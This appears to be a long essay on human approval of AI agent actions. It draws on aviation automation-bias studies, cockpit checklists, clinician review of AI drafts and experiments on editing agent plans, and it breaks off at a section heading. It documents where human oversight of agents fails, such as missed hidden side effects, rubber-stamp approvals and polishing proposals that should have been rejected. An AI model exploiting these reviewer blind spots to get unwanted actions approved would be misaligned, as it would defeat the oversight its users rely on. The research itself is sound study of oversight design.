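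In *management by consent*, automation proposes an action and takes it only after the pilot agrees. In *management by exception*, it acts unless the pilot stops it. An autopilot that levels off by itself at a preset altitude works by exception, because the pilots have to intervene only if they don't want it to. For coding agents, manual approval is management by consent. Auto mode is closer to management by exception, since the user can interrupt the agent but is rarely asked for approval.

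A pilot who doesn't notice that an action is bad will let it happen whether or not the system requires consent. Requiring consent looks safer because nothing happens without a decision, but it also takes up the pilot's attention for every good action.

### Changing the route in a flight computer

A flight management computer stores an airliner's route and guides the autopilot along it. When air traffic control changes the route of a Boeing 757, one of the pilots types the change into a keypad. The computer works out the new path and draws it on the map as a dashed line, next to the route the aircraft is still following, and a key marked EXEC lights up. The pilot can then press EXEC to make the new path active, or erase the change and stay on the existing route. Airlines generally want the other pilot to check the change before EXEC is pressed.

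In December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending at night toward Cali, Colombia, and its crew wanted to fly straight to a radio beacon called Rozo, labeled R on their chart. When one of the pilots typed R, the computer listed several beacons, and the first was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. The pilot selected Romeo and executed the change, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. The crew noticed and turned back, but they had continued to descend, and the aircraft hit a ridge, killing 159 of the 163 people aboard. Colombia's investigators found that the pilot had not verified the selection or obtained the other pilot's agreement, both of which the airline's procedures required.

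The interface gave the crew a pause, a preview and a second reviewer, but they used none of them. They were also short of time because they had just accepted a different runway. Chou (1990) had already described how demanding in-flight programming is for pilots, especially on approach, when flying the aircraft takes most of their attention.

### When consent breaks down

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots notice problems before they agree. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction combined goals that the aircraft could not meet together, or the instruction was fine but the automation would carry it out inappropriately.

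The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly likely to miss conflicts caused by how the automation would carry out the instruction, and most likely to miss them when it did more than they expected. For example, a pilot might confirm that the aircraft will descend but overlook that it will also change speed.

Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the displays and to pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do next. A pilot who doesn't know what to expect has nothing to compare the proposal with. The experiment shows that consent often fails, but it can't show that consent is worse than working by exception, because no group worked that way.

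The same weakness appears in Wu and colleagues' tests of commands with hidden effects. Their reviewer model judged much better when shown what a command had changed. Both studies suggest that a prompt should display the full consequences of an action, including any the user didn't request.

### Following an aid that is wrong

Consent also fails when the evidence against a proposal is in plain view. *Automation*, the psychologist Skitka's final report to NASA, describes experiments she developed with Kathleen Mosier's group at NASA's Ames Research Center to measure errors of omission and commission.

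In the first study, 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching gauges and a map. They also pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always right.

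The session had 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and for another six it recommended something the instruments contradicted. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while people without it missed 0.18. People with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, so they caught about 35% of them. Only one person followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

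People with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. This comparison counts every error equally, which may be reasonable for button presses in a simulator. It would be a poor way to judge an AI agent, because the harm from deleting a database could outweigh the time saved on hundreds of other commands.

People who made more errors of both kinds were more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility. They answered after the session, so some may have been explaining their behavior rather than reporting what caused it.

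Skitka's second experiment tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation from the aid. Each student also received one of three kinds of training, and the table shows how many of the six wrong recommendations students followed after each kind.

| What the training said | Wrong recommendations followed | Catch rate |
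|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 of 6 | 36% |
| You must check the aid against the instruments | 3.31 of 6 | 45% |
| People tend to rely too much on such aids, in these two ways, and you must check | 2.59 of 6 | 57% |

Only the training about automation bias reliably reduced these errors. Neither the "Verify" label nor a second person had a measurable effect. None of the measures reduced errors of omission. The experiment could have missed modest benefits, because its 96 crews and solo participants were spread over so many conditions. The second person in each pair was also busy with multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

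The label's failure matters for approval interfaces because adding a warning is one of the easiest changes a designer can make. The training result is more encouraging, but Skitka doesn't report how often the trained students ignored correct recommendations. Hearing about automation bias may have made them better at spotting the aid's mistakes, or just more suspicious of everything it recommended.

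Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of computerized airliners similar opportunities for error in simulated flights. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly help. Skitka cites a companion study at NASA in which two-pilot crews still showed the bias.

These experiments may overstate how well people would catch an AI agent's errors. The aid was wrong or silent on 12 of 100 events, so participants were regularly reminded that it could fail. An agent's user may review hundreds of sound proposals before a bad one, which the prevalence effect makes easier to miss.

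### Pilots who planned their own routes

If people accept bad proposals because they only have to agree, making them produce the answer themselves might help. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested this on 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool to reroute flights around bad weather.

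In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on points on a map, and the computer filled in fuel, arrival time and altitudes. The on-request version added a search tool that let the pilot set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route that met them. The automatic version had both tools and displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

Ten pilots used each version on the same four cases. The researchers built the third case around a bad suggestion. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, so it proposed an eastern route that passed between two severe thunderstorms, which could easily have merged.

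| Outcome | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route, a reasonable one | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 2: chose the more efficient direction, which the computer favored | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier write-up by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". That compares four pilots with one, in groups of ten. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

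The first case is stronger evidence that suggestions influence pilots, because the differences there are too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't show that the suggestions did harm, since the routes the sketching group preferred were no more correct than the computer's. Most of the sketching group's routes stayed farther from the storm.

The pilots' remarks as they worked help explain why. Pilots in the sketching group who drew a northern route had to decide where to turn back toward the destination, so they zoomed in on the part of the map where the shorter path ran close to the forecast storm. Several then asked what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots who received a complete route mostly checked it on the national map, where it looked fine.

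Sketching therefore helped because of what it made pilots look at. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, and the third case supports them. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out alternatives in a different direction, more than in either other group, yet four of the ten still chose the poor route. Several of these pilots drew a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's suggestion without examining it as critically as their own. One said afterward that he preferred the western route.

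Unlike reviewers who click without reading, these pilots examined the options, but they held the alternative to a stricter standard than the suggestion. They would have scored well on measures of effort, such as review time or the number of options opened.

Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, four pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking about 8 minutes longer. In the third, one pilot flew around the storm and burned 24% more fuel than a sensible western route would have. Another ended up with the dangerous eastern route without the computer's help, by choosing one point at a time and never comparing the whole route with an alternative.

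The sketching pilots never saw a suggestion, so the experiment compares planning with reviewing. It doesn't test people who commit to their own answer before reviewing the computer's. Layton and colleagues propose a different remedy: having the computer offer the best route on each side of the storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They warn that pilots might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one.

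The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith (1997) concludes from both groups that a suggestion shown early affects how people understand the situation as well as which solution they choose.

Airline dispatchers now review AI suggestions in their daily work. In a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32% of the route improvements suggested by a program called Flyways, according to Aerospace America. Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts, though neither rate measures how many of the decisions were right. The dispatchers may be more careful, but refusing is also less disruptive for them because they already have a workable flight plan, whereas a user who refuses an agent's command holds up the task.

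### How checklists turn into recitation

In a challenge-and-response checklist, one pilot reads out an item and the other checks it and states its condition. The Flight Safety Foundation distinguishes a "do list", which pilots carry out as they read it, from a "verification list", which they use to check work they have already done. Some airlines require both pilots to confirm each item.

A checklist callout works only if the person answering looks at the controls it covers. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain who glances over an overhead panel before a flight and sees every switch in its usual place. When the first officer calls out "Pressurization?", the captain looks at the dial for the landing altitude and answers "Set". The answer would be the same even if another pressurization control were in the wrong position.

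A Helios Airways Boeing 737 crashed in August 2005 after maintenance staff had apparently left its pressurization system in manual mode. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes how the crew missed the setting during their preflight procedures and again on two checklists, one before starting the engines and one after takeoff. The crew passed out from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people aboard.

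Such failures recur in serious accidents. In a 2008 presentation, *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, the same two researchers looked at 27 major US airline accidents from 1987 to 2001 that were attributed mainly to crew error. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch the omission.

Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 flights at three airlines from the cockpit's spare seat to see how often checks fail on ordinary flights. He recorded 899 departures from procedure, however minor. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot, and 314 involved flying and operating the aircraft. In nearly half of the checklist deviations, pilots either answered without looking or skipped the setup they were supposed to do from memory and did it while reading the list, making one pass instead of two.

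The crews caught or discussed only 18% of the deviations, and the rate depended heavily on the kind of mistake. They caught 32 of 62 errors in configuring the aircraft's systems but only one of 113 omitted verifications. A wrongly set system often has noticeable effects, while a skipped check usually has no visible consequence. In the 31 flights that the researchers examined for outcomes, 89% of deviations had no visible consequence. Similarly, a user who approves an agent's actions without reading the requests usually sees nothing go wrong.

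These figures don't mean that airline crews are careless, because a flight offers so many opportunities for deviation that Dismukes and Berman put the rate at probably well under 1%. Their one observer judged whether pilots were looking at an item partly from the direction of their heads. The pilots knew they were being watched, so they may have been more careful than usual. Other studies found higher catch rates, including 63% in a simulator, perhaps because they recorded fewer trivial deviations.

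Rank affected the cross-checks too. When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations and first officers caught 12.1%. Dismukes and Berman point out that a first officer may hesitate to keep correcting a captain over small things. Some of the gap could therefore come from first officers who noticed a deviation but said nothing, and better displays would not fix that problem.

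They recommend splitting up checklist items that cover several controls and specifying a response for each. A pilot who has to state the position of the pressurization switch has more reason to look at it than one who can answer "Set". The study didn't test this change, and pilots can learn to recite the expected position without looking.

Electronic checklists go further by sensing some settings directly, so confirming those settings no longer depends on whether the pilot looked. Boorman (2001) reports that about 7,000 pilots had trained on the Boeing 777's version and that it had consistently prevented errors, but acknowledges that this was practical experience and not scientific proof.

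### What carries over to agent approval

The problem of hidden side effects applies most directly to AI agents. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's study did worst when the automation did more than they expected, even though they were working with one type of aircraft that they knew well. An agent can write a new command for every step, so its user has even less chance to learn what effects to expect.

Designers can borrow the cockpit checklist only to a limited extent, because an agent's actions are not a small, known set like those in a cockpit. An airline knows in advance which switches matter before takeoff and where each should be, so it can prescribe the right answer and engineers can build a sensor to check it. A company could do the same for an agent's routine operations, such as by requiring a backup before any change to a database, but nobody has written down a good answer for an unfamiliar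 command.

Time pressure also differs, because an aircraft keeps descending while its crew thinks, whereas an agent can wait for hours. A designer can therefore give reviewers time for a high-stakes decision without creating the kind of danger that a delay would cause in the air. Reviewers may not use that time, though, because they are in a hurry to get on with their work.

Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' flying experience and their performance. In Skitka's study, a short lesson about automation bias reduced errors of commission among students, none of whom were pilots. Companies could easily give agent users such a lesson, but Skitka tested the students right after it, and the effect might have faded weeks later.

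Most people who use an agent have no one to cross-check their approvals. An organization could assign a second reviewer, as hospitals do for some medicines. But Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone, and Berman saw real crews let most deviations pass. A second reviewer who reads the same prompt may miss the same hidden effect. A reviewer who can inspect the files or run the command in a copy of the project has a better chance of catching it.

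## Correcting an AI's suggested answer

When a proposal is nearly right, a reviewer who can only approve or reject it must either let the error through or send back the good part with the bad. An edit option lets the reviewer fix the error and keep the rest, and it might also make people review more carefully. The argument is that people have to read a proposal to edit it, and that they will notice errors as they read and fix them. The argument also depends on the edit option not leading people to approve proposals they would otherwise have rejected.

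Researchers have tested parts of this argument on people who check AI answers such as labels in medical notes, figures from company reports and draft replies to patients. These answers are easier to correct than many agent actions because there is usually a right version.

### Editing requires reading, but an edit button doesn't

A reviewer who can edit a suggestion can still approve it as quickly as without that option. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports both careful and hasty checking in an early experiment with 18 clinicians, 14 of them still in medical school. The participants marked the medical terms in hospital notes and matched each one to a label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In the second stage, most of them received notes in which software had already marked many terms and chosen labels.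 They could accept each suggestion with one click, change its label, or delete it.

Some participants accepted suggestions in less than a second. Screen recordings showed that they dealt with the suggestions first and then went back to scan the rest of the text. The people who saved the most time tended to make more errors.

Most participants still checked well. They accepted more than 99% of the entirely correct suggestions, and the median participant accepted only 17% of the wrong labels unchanged. A single reviewer with those rates would catch 83% of wrong labels, reject less than 1% of correct suggestions, and have a *d′* of at least 3.3, compared with about 1.8 for the people who approved every action in Yan's study. But one participant accepted 8% of the wrong labels and another accepted 58%, and this difference was unrelated to how well they had annotated notes in the first stage.

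These clinicians knew the material, and checking suggestions was their whole task. Everyone who received suggestions could edit them, so the experiment can't show whether the edit option made anyone more careful.

### Some errors survive a careful reading

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that shows which errors people notice. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants saw a table with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 those from other indirect sources. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modeled the errors on ones that language models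 make with such tables.

People caught 82% of the errors in which the figure contained a typo, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. On one table, a correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

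These people took their time, spending an average of about 55 seconds on a screen whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Someone can compare digits without understanding emissions accounting, but they can't spot a broken rule they don't understand, however often they reread it. A user has the same problem when reading an agent's shell command without knowing what one of its flags does.

Reviewers' expectations also affect how well they correct an AI's suggestions. In the first stage of Levy and colleagues' experiment, the clinicians marked each term themselves, and some then saw a list of ten recommended labels. For one group, the researchers removed the right label from some lists where it would normally have appeared. That group annotated 53% of these terms correctly, compared with 76% for the other groups, including one that had no recommendations. Some people chose a related label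 instead, and others decided that the vocabulary had no match.

In the second stage, the software labeled a patient's persistent cough "persistence", a concept defined as mental perseverance, and 10 people accepted the label. The screen showed each concept's category, and they could have used a button to see the definition. One group also saw flags marking labels as high or low confidence, but the flags made no noticeable difference, much like the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment.

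*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes six physicians who wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A single invented entry is too little evidence to estimate how often physicians catch such errors.

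*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports a larger improvement in notes produced by speech recognition, where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that don't fit the sentence, which may make its errors easier to spot than fluent but false statements from a language model.

Omissions may be especially hard to catch, according to the same review, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Levy and colleagues measured a version of this problem using terms that the software had left unmarked. The median person with suggestions annotated 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for the median person without suggestions. Only three people worked without suggestions, so that comparison is shaky. But the people with suggestions also did an average of 12% worse than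 they had on similar terms in the first stage, while those without improved by 4%.

The annotators didn't notice the change. All of them said afterward that the suggestions had made it easier to annotate the remaining terms. One, whose rate had fallen from 63% to 37%, reported double-checking for anything missing. Someone who corrects an agent's email may likewise feel thorough but not notice that the agent left out an attachment.

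### Why people leave errors they have seen

Even when reviewers see a problem, they may decide it isn't worth fixing. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied nine eye doctors in India who answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch and edited AI drafts for others. In a third setup, they couldn't edit the draft directly and had to tell the model what to change.

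One doctor remembered a draft that told patients they could take a "head bath" one week after surgery. The doctor would have said two weeks but sent the advice unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Others reported the same habit. The draft wasn't necessarily mistaken, since doctors can reasonably disagree about a week, but the doctor approved advice they disagreed with.

Saving effort gives people a reason to do this. *Effort asymmetry* is the difference in work between approving a proposal and choosing another response. The doctors' times show how large this difference can be.

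| What the doctor did | Average time per answer |
|---|---|
| Left the editable draft unchanged | about 21 s (calculated from the other averages) |
| Edited the draft directly | 50 s |
| Wrote an answer from scratch | 52 s |
| Changed the draft through instructions | 85 s |

Doctors took about as long to edit a draft as to write an answer, so editable drafts saved time only when the doctors left them unchanged. They changed 34 of 144 editable drafts, or 23.6%. The questions that led to edits may have been harder, which would make editing look slower than it is. Levy and colleagues similarly found that people given a wrong suggested label took an average of 5 seconds longer than people who annotated from scratch.

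Doctors who left drafts alone weren't necessarily careless. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated both kinds of AI-assisted answer as more accurate and complete than answers written from scratch. Harmful ratings were rare, with 14 for answers written from scratch, 7 for directly edited drafts and 5 for drafts changed through instructions. If most drafts were better than what the doctors would have written, accepting most of them was sensible. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the study can't show how many bad drafts the doctors would have caught.

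Clinicians answering real patients appear to edit much more. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a 16-week trial at a Dutch-speaking hospital in which clinicians sent 919 replies and started 58% of them from the AI's draft. They kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in only 43% of those replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending.

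The quality of the drafts could explain much of the difference. The Indian doctors answered standard questions, while a reply to a real patient has to fit that person's history. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had a physician examine 100 drafted replies to patients in Stanford's health system, and 57 contained at least one error. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers chose half of the drafts from those an automated checker had flagged.

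*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) points out that heavy editing defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time, while light editing risks sending poor text to the patient. Neither the amount of editing nor the time it takes shows which problem is occurring.

### Optional editing and required correction

An edit button makes it easier for reviewers to object, because they can fix a small fault without rejecting the whole proposal and waiting for another. Objecting becomes harder if the interface requires them to supply the right answer whenever they reject a proposal.

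Beck and colleagues let everyone mark a suggestion as incorrect, but required a random half to then type the correct figure. The researchers scored only the last seven of ten tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with right ones. People who had to type a figure flagged fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as one would expect if they were avoiding work, but also rejected fewer of the right ones.

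In *Bias in the Loop* (Harvard Data Science Review, 2026), people who had to make corrections had slightly higher raw accuracy (68%) than people who only had to click (66%). The abstract mentions the first two results but not the drop in false rejections, so someone who read only the abstract would conclude that requiring corrections made people worse at the task.

The scoring explains how both can be true. In terms of the catch rate *H* and the false rejection rate *F*,

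accuracy = [4*H* + 3(1 − *F*)] / 7.

For accuracy to rise by two percentage points while *H* falls, *F* must fall by at least 4.7 points, plus another 1.3 points for each point *H* falls. The requirement therefore reduced false rejections by more percentage points than it reduced catches.

Accuracy didn't differ between the groups in a regression that adjusted for people's age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task. Adjusting for time is questionable because the requirement to type a figure affects how long the task takes. But neither analysis suggests that people became worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. The pattern looks mostly like a shift in criterion, with people needing to be more suspicious before they objected.

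Avoiding effort may not be the only cause. A person has to find the correct figure before typing it. Someone who suspects the AI's figure, searches the table and finds nothing better has a good reason to withdraw the objection. That would reduce false rejections without reducing the number of wrong figures caught, which would be an improvement in judgment. The experiment can't distinguish this from reluctance to type. It also counts any flag on a wrong figure as a catch, whatever the person typed afterward.

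The confusing electricity table makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Its suggested answer was probably one of the three correct ones counted in those figures, since everyone saw the same suggestion. Most people rejected it, so anyone who accepted it just to avoid typing got credit for a right answer.

For an agent, the trade-off would depend on how common bad actions are. Suppose that requiring reviewers to make corrections lowers the catch rate by 3 percentage points and the false rejection rate by 8.7, which would fit the two-point rise in accuracy. Among 1,000 actions, 20 of them bad, reviewers would wrongly reject about 85 fewer good actions and let through an average of 0.6 more bad ones. That might be acceptable for file edits but not for payments. All of these numbers are invented except the two-point rise. The experiment's participants also had no stake in the companies'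 figures.

To make people more willing to object, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct the ones the first group flags. An AI agent can often make the correction itself, so objecting takes little more than a click, but the reviewer then has to review the new proposal too.

These studies don't show how an optional edit button affects review. Testing that would require showing the same proposals to two groups of reviewers, one that can only approve or reject them and one that can also edit them. Neither Beck and colleagues nor Levy and colleagues made that comparison, and Sharma and colleagues compared editing with writing.

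Making correction easy may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Picking another category should take hardly more effort than picking the suggested one, so effort can't explain much of the drop. The radiologists more likely found the suggestion convincing or doubted their own reading of a difficult image.

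### Bonuses, early errors and attitudes to AI

To encourage people to be careful, Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was too small or too hard to win, or because people were already doing their best on a task that some of them didn't fully understand. Making pilots accountable for their performance hadn't significantly helped in Mosier and colleagues' study either.

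Early errors had no lasting effect on performance. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half, but the two groups performed about equally on the remaining seven. This goes against the idea that early errors make people check an AI more closely, though three suggestions may be too few to form an impression, and participants who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious.

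Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. About 44% of them had answered six questions about these attitudes a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with less favorable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The link remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time on the task.

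More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so a general readiness to reject suggestions raised accuracy. The skeptics' higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that they are better judges. If an agent's proposals were nearly all sound, the same readiness would mostly produce false rejections, and the skeptics could easily be less accurate. Attitudes also weren't randomly assigned, so something else that skeptical people have in common might explain the difference in accuracy.

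An organization that wants more rejections could still choose skeptical reviewers. Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may miss errors when they check their own systems.

### People trust a forecast more when they can adjust it

The last assumption in the argument for editing is that being able to make changes doesn't lower reviewers' standard for approval. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) give some reason to doubt this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They were trying to solve the reverse problem, that people often refuse to use a statistical model once they know it makes mistakes, even if it predicts better than they do.

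In one experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a math test, using nine facts about each student. They could use their own forecasts or a model's, and more accurate forecasts earned them more money. Everyone knew that the model was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it.

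The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted change.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Adjusting a forecast by 2 percentiles does little to correct an average error of 17.5. If people had wanted the option in order to fix bad forecasts, more of them should have chosen it when larger adjustments were allowed. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome and cared little about how much they had.

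Being able to adjust the forecasts also improved people's opinion of the model. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% later chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. They also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. But this may be partly because the people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't seen how inaccurate their own forecasts would be.

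Greater trust in the model helped in this task. In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, while those who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2. People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles did about as well, at 17.9. Those who could change them freely did worse, at 20.3. People had chosen their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But people who could change the forecasts freely also did worse than those who used the model unchanged in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods at random.

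Approval prompts are meant to catch an agent's bad actions. If an edit button makes an agent seem more trustworthy, reviewers may approve more of its bad actions along with the good ones. The forecasting experiments make this plausible but don't test it. Participants decided once, in advance, whether to rely on the model for a whole set of forecasts, which is more like deciding to use an agent than approving one of its actions. The experiments also didn't measure whether participants noticed the model's worst forecasts.

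In the first experiment, people who saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely ended up an average of 8.2 percentiles away from them, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing them. Staying close to the model's forecasts improved accuracy because the model was better than the participants, but staying close to a bad suggestion does harm.

### Polishing a proposal that should have been rejected

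Suppose an agent proposes to email every customer about a price increase that the company hasn't approved. The reviewer corrects a typo in the draft, shortens the second paragraph and presses send. Editing the text couldn't fix the problem, because the email shouldn't have been sent at all. The form that Beck and colleagues used couldn't have helped either, since there is no correct value to enter for an action that shouldn't happen.

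Levy and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this situation. Some of the software's annotations put the wrong label on a real medical term and needed correcting. Others needed deleting, such as one that marked the word "sister" as a medical concept and one that ran across the end of a sentence. In the group of five people who saw these annotations, the median person accepted 20% of the wrong labels, and the group kept an average of 33% of the annotations that needed deleting.

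None of the clinicians in the other groups had marked "sister" or the other cases the researchers describe. People would not have created these annotations themselves, but left them in place when the software did. Effort is a poor explanation, because deleting an annotation took one click, the same as accepting it. The gap between 20% and 33% is only suggestive, because it rests on five people and compares a median with an average.

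Sharma and colleagues classified 142 changes the eye doctors made to the AI's drafts. Of these, 27 corrected wrong or ambiguous content, 43 added missing information, 63 removed unneeded detail, and 9 improved the wording. Shorter answers may well have been better for patients. But the cuts and wording changes, about half of the total, didn't concern whether the advice was right, so an edit is weak evidence that the reviewer considered that question.

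This makes logs of heavily edited proposals easy to misread. Many studies of AI-drafted replies measure *edit distance*, roughly the number of characters or words changed. By that measure, the reviewer who tidied the price announcement was more engaged than one who read and approved it unchanged, even though both let the same email go out. To find out whether editing has this effect, an experimenter would have to include some proposals that no edit could make acceptable and count how many the reviewers approved.

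Beck and colleagues' advice to separate judging from correcting might also help here, though they proposed it for a different reason. The interface could ask whether the email should be sent at all before it lets the reviewer edit the text. Reviewers could learn to click through that question without thinking about it too, and the idea still needs to be tested.

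## Editing an agent's plan or replacing its action

Unlike correcting a wrong label in a medical note, changing an agent's action can affect every later step, because the agent receives the result and uses it to decide what to do next. Suppose an agent arranging a trip asks to book a flight on Tuesday, and the reviewer corrects the date to Wednesday. The hotel booking that the agent made earlier still starts on Tuesday, and the agent may or may not change it.

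Users can also edit the plan before the agent starts work. They often want changes, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. But users can edit only the plan's text. The agent still has to turn each line into actions, and it may not interpret the text as the user intended.

### How one edit affects later steps

LangChain recommends small edits, and its newer pause mode requires an edited call to use the same tool as the original, whereas the older mode lets the reviewer substitute a different one. The newer mode can reject an edit that leaves out a required file name, but it can't detect a wrong one. A developer can turn off the note informing the model of an edit, which leaves the model with only its original call and a result that may not match it.

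The guide gives no measurements of how often edits cause trouble. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured the effects of replacing a single action. The agents worked in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where they issued refunds, handled recalls and recorded damaged stock. The researchers took failed runs, restored the exact state before one action, substituted another action, and let the same agent continue. AI models chose the replacements, so the results provide little evidence about human attention, but they show how one change affects the rest of a run.

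In one run, an agent paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries but failed to send a complete email about them. Seven of the 13 models replaced the email with one that led to success in all five continuations. When the agent repeated its original email, one continuation in five succeeded. Another model changed the refund that came just before the email from €2.66 to €12.26, and success fell from three of five continuations to none. The task required every refund to be correct to the cent, and the agent couldn't take one back, so this edit probably made success impossible.

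Agents sometimes recover without help, so repeating the original action is a useful comparison when measuring the effect of an edit. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random points and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Crediting the reviewer with every success that follows an edit would therefore overestimate how much editing helps.

A second test was more like an approval prompt. Five models monitored runs in progress, saw each irreversible action before it happened, and could replace one action per run. They intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points. The models were better at recognizing that a run needed help than at choosing a change that would fix it.

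GPT-6.1 Sol, which raised success the least, usually made the agent read a document or an order, often early in the run, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The model raised success by 31 points, but by 45 when it was given the whole run and told that the run had failed. A person answering an approval prompt can't see the rest of the run or know whether it will fail.

Changes to a plan can also have less effect than they first appear to. *The Default Trap* (2026) tested agents on retail and airline tasks with and without a written plan that set their priorities. The plan shifted what the agents looked up first by 82 to 100 percentage points, but success rates changed by between −6.7 and +5.1 points, which could be chance. A user who sees an agent follow the first line of an edited plan can't assume the edit will improve the result.

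Vague wording can lead agents to misinterpret plans. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people tried to fix teams of agents by editing the messages the agents sent one another. They made 24 edits over eight sessions, 14 of which dealt with plans at the wrong level of detail, which another agent could interpret in its own way.

### An experiment with 248 people

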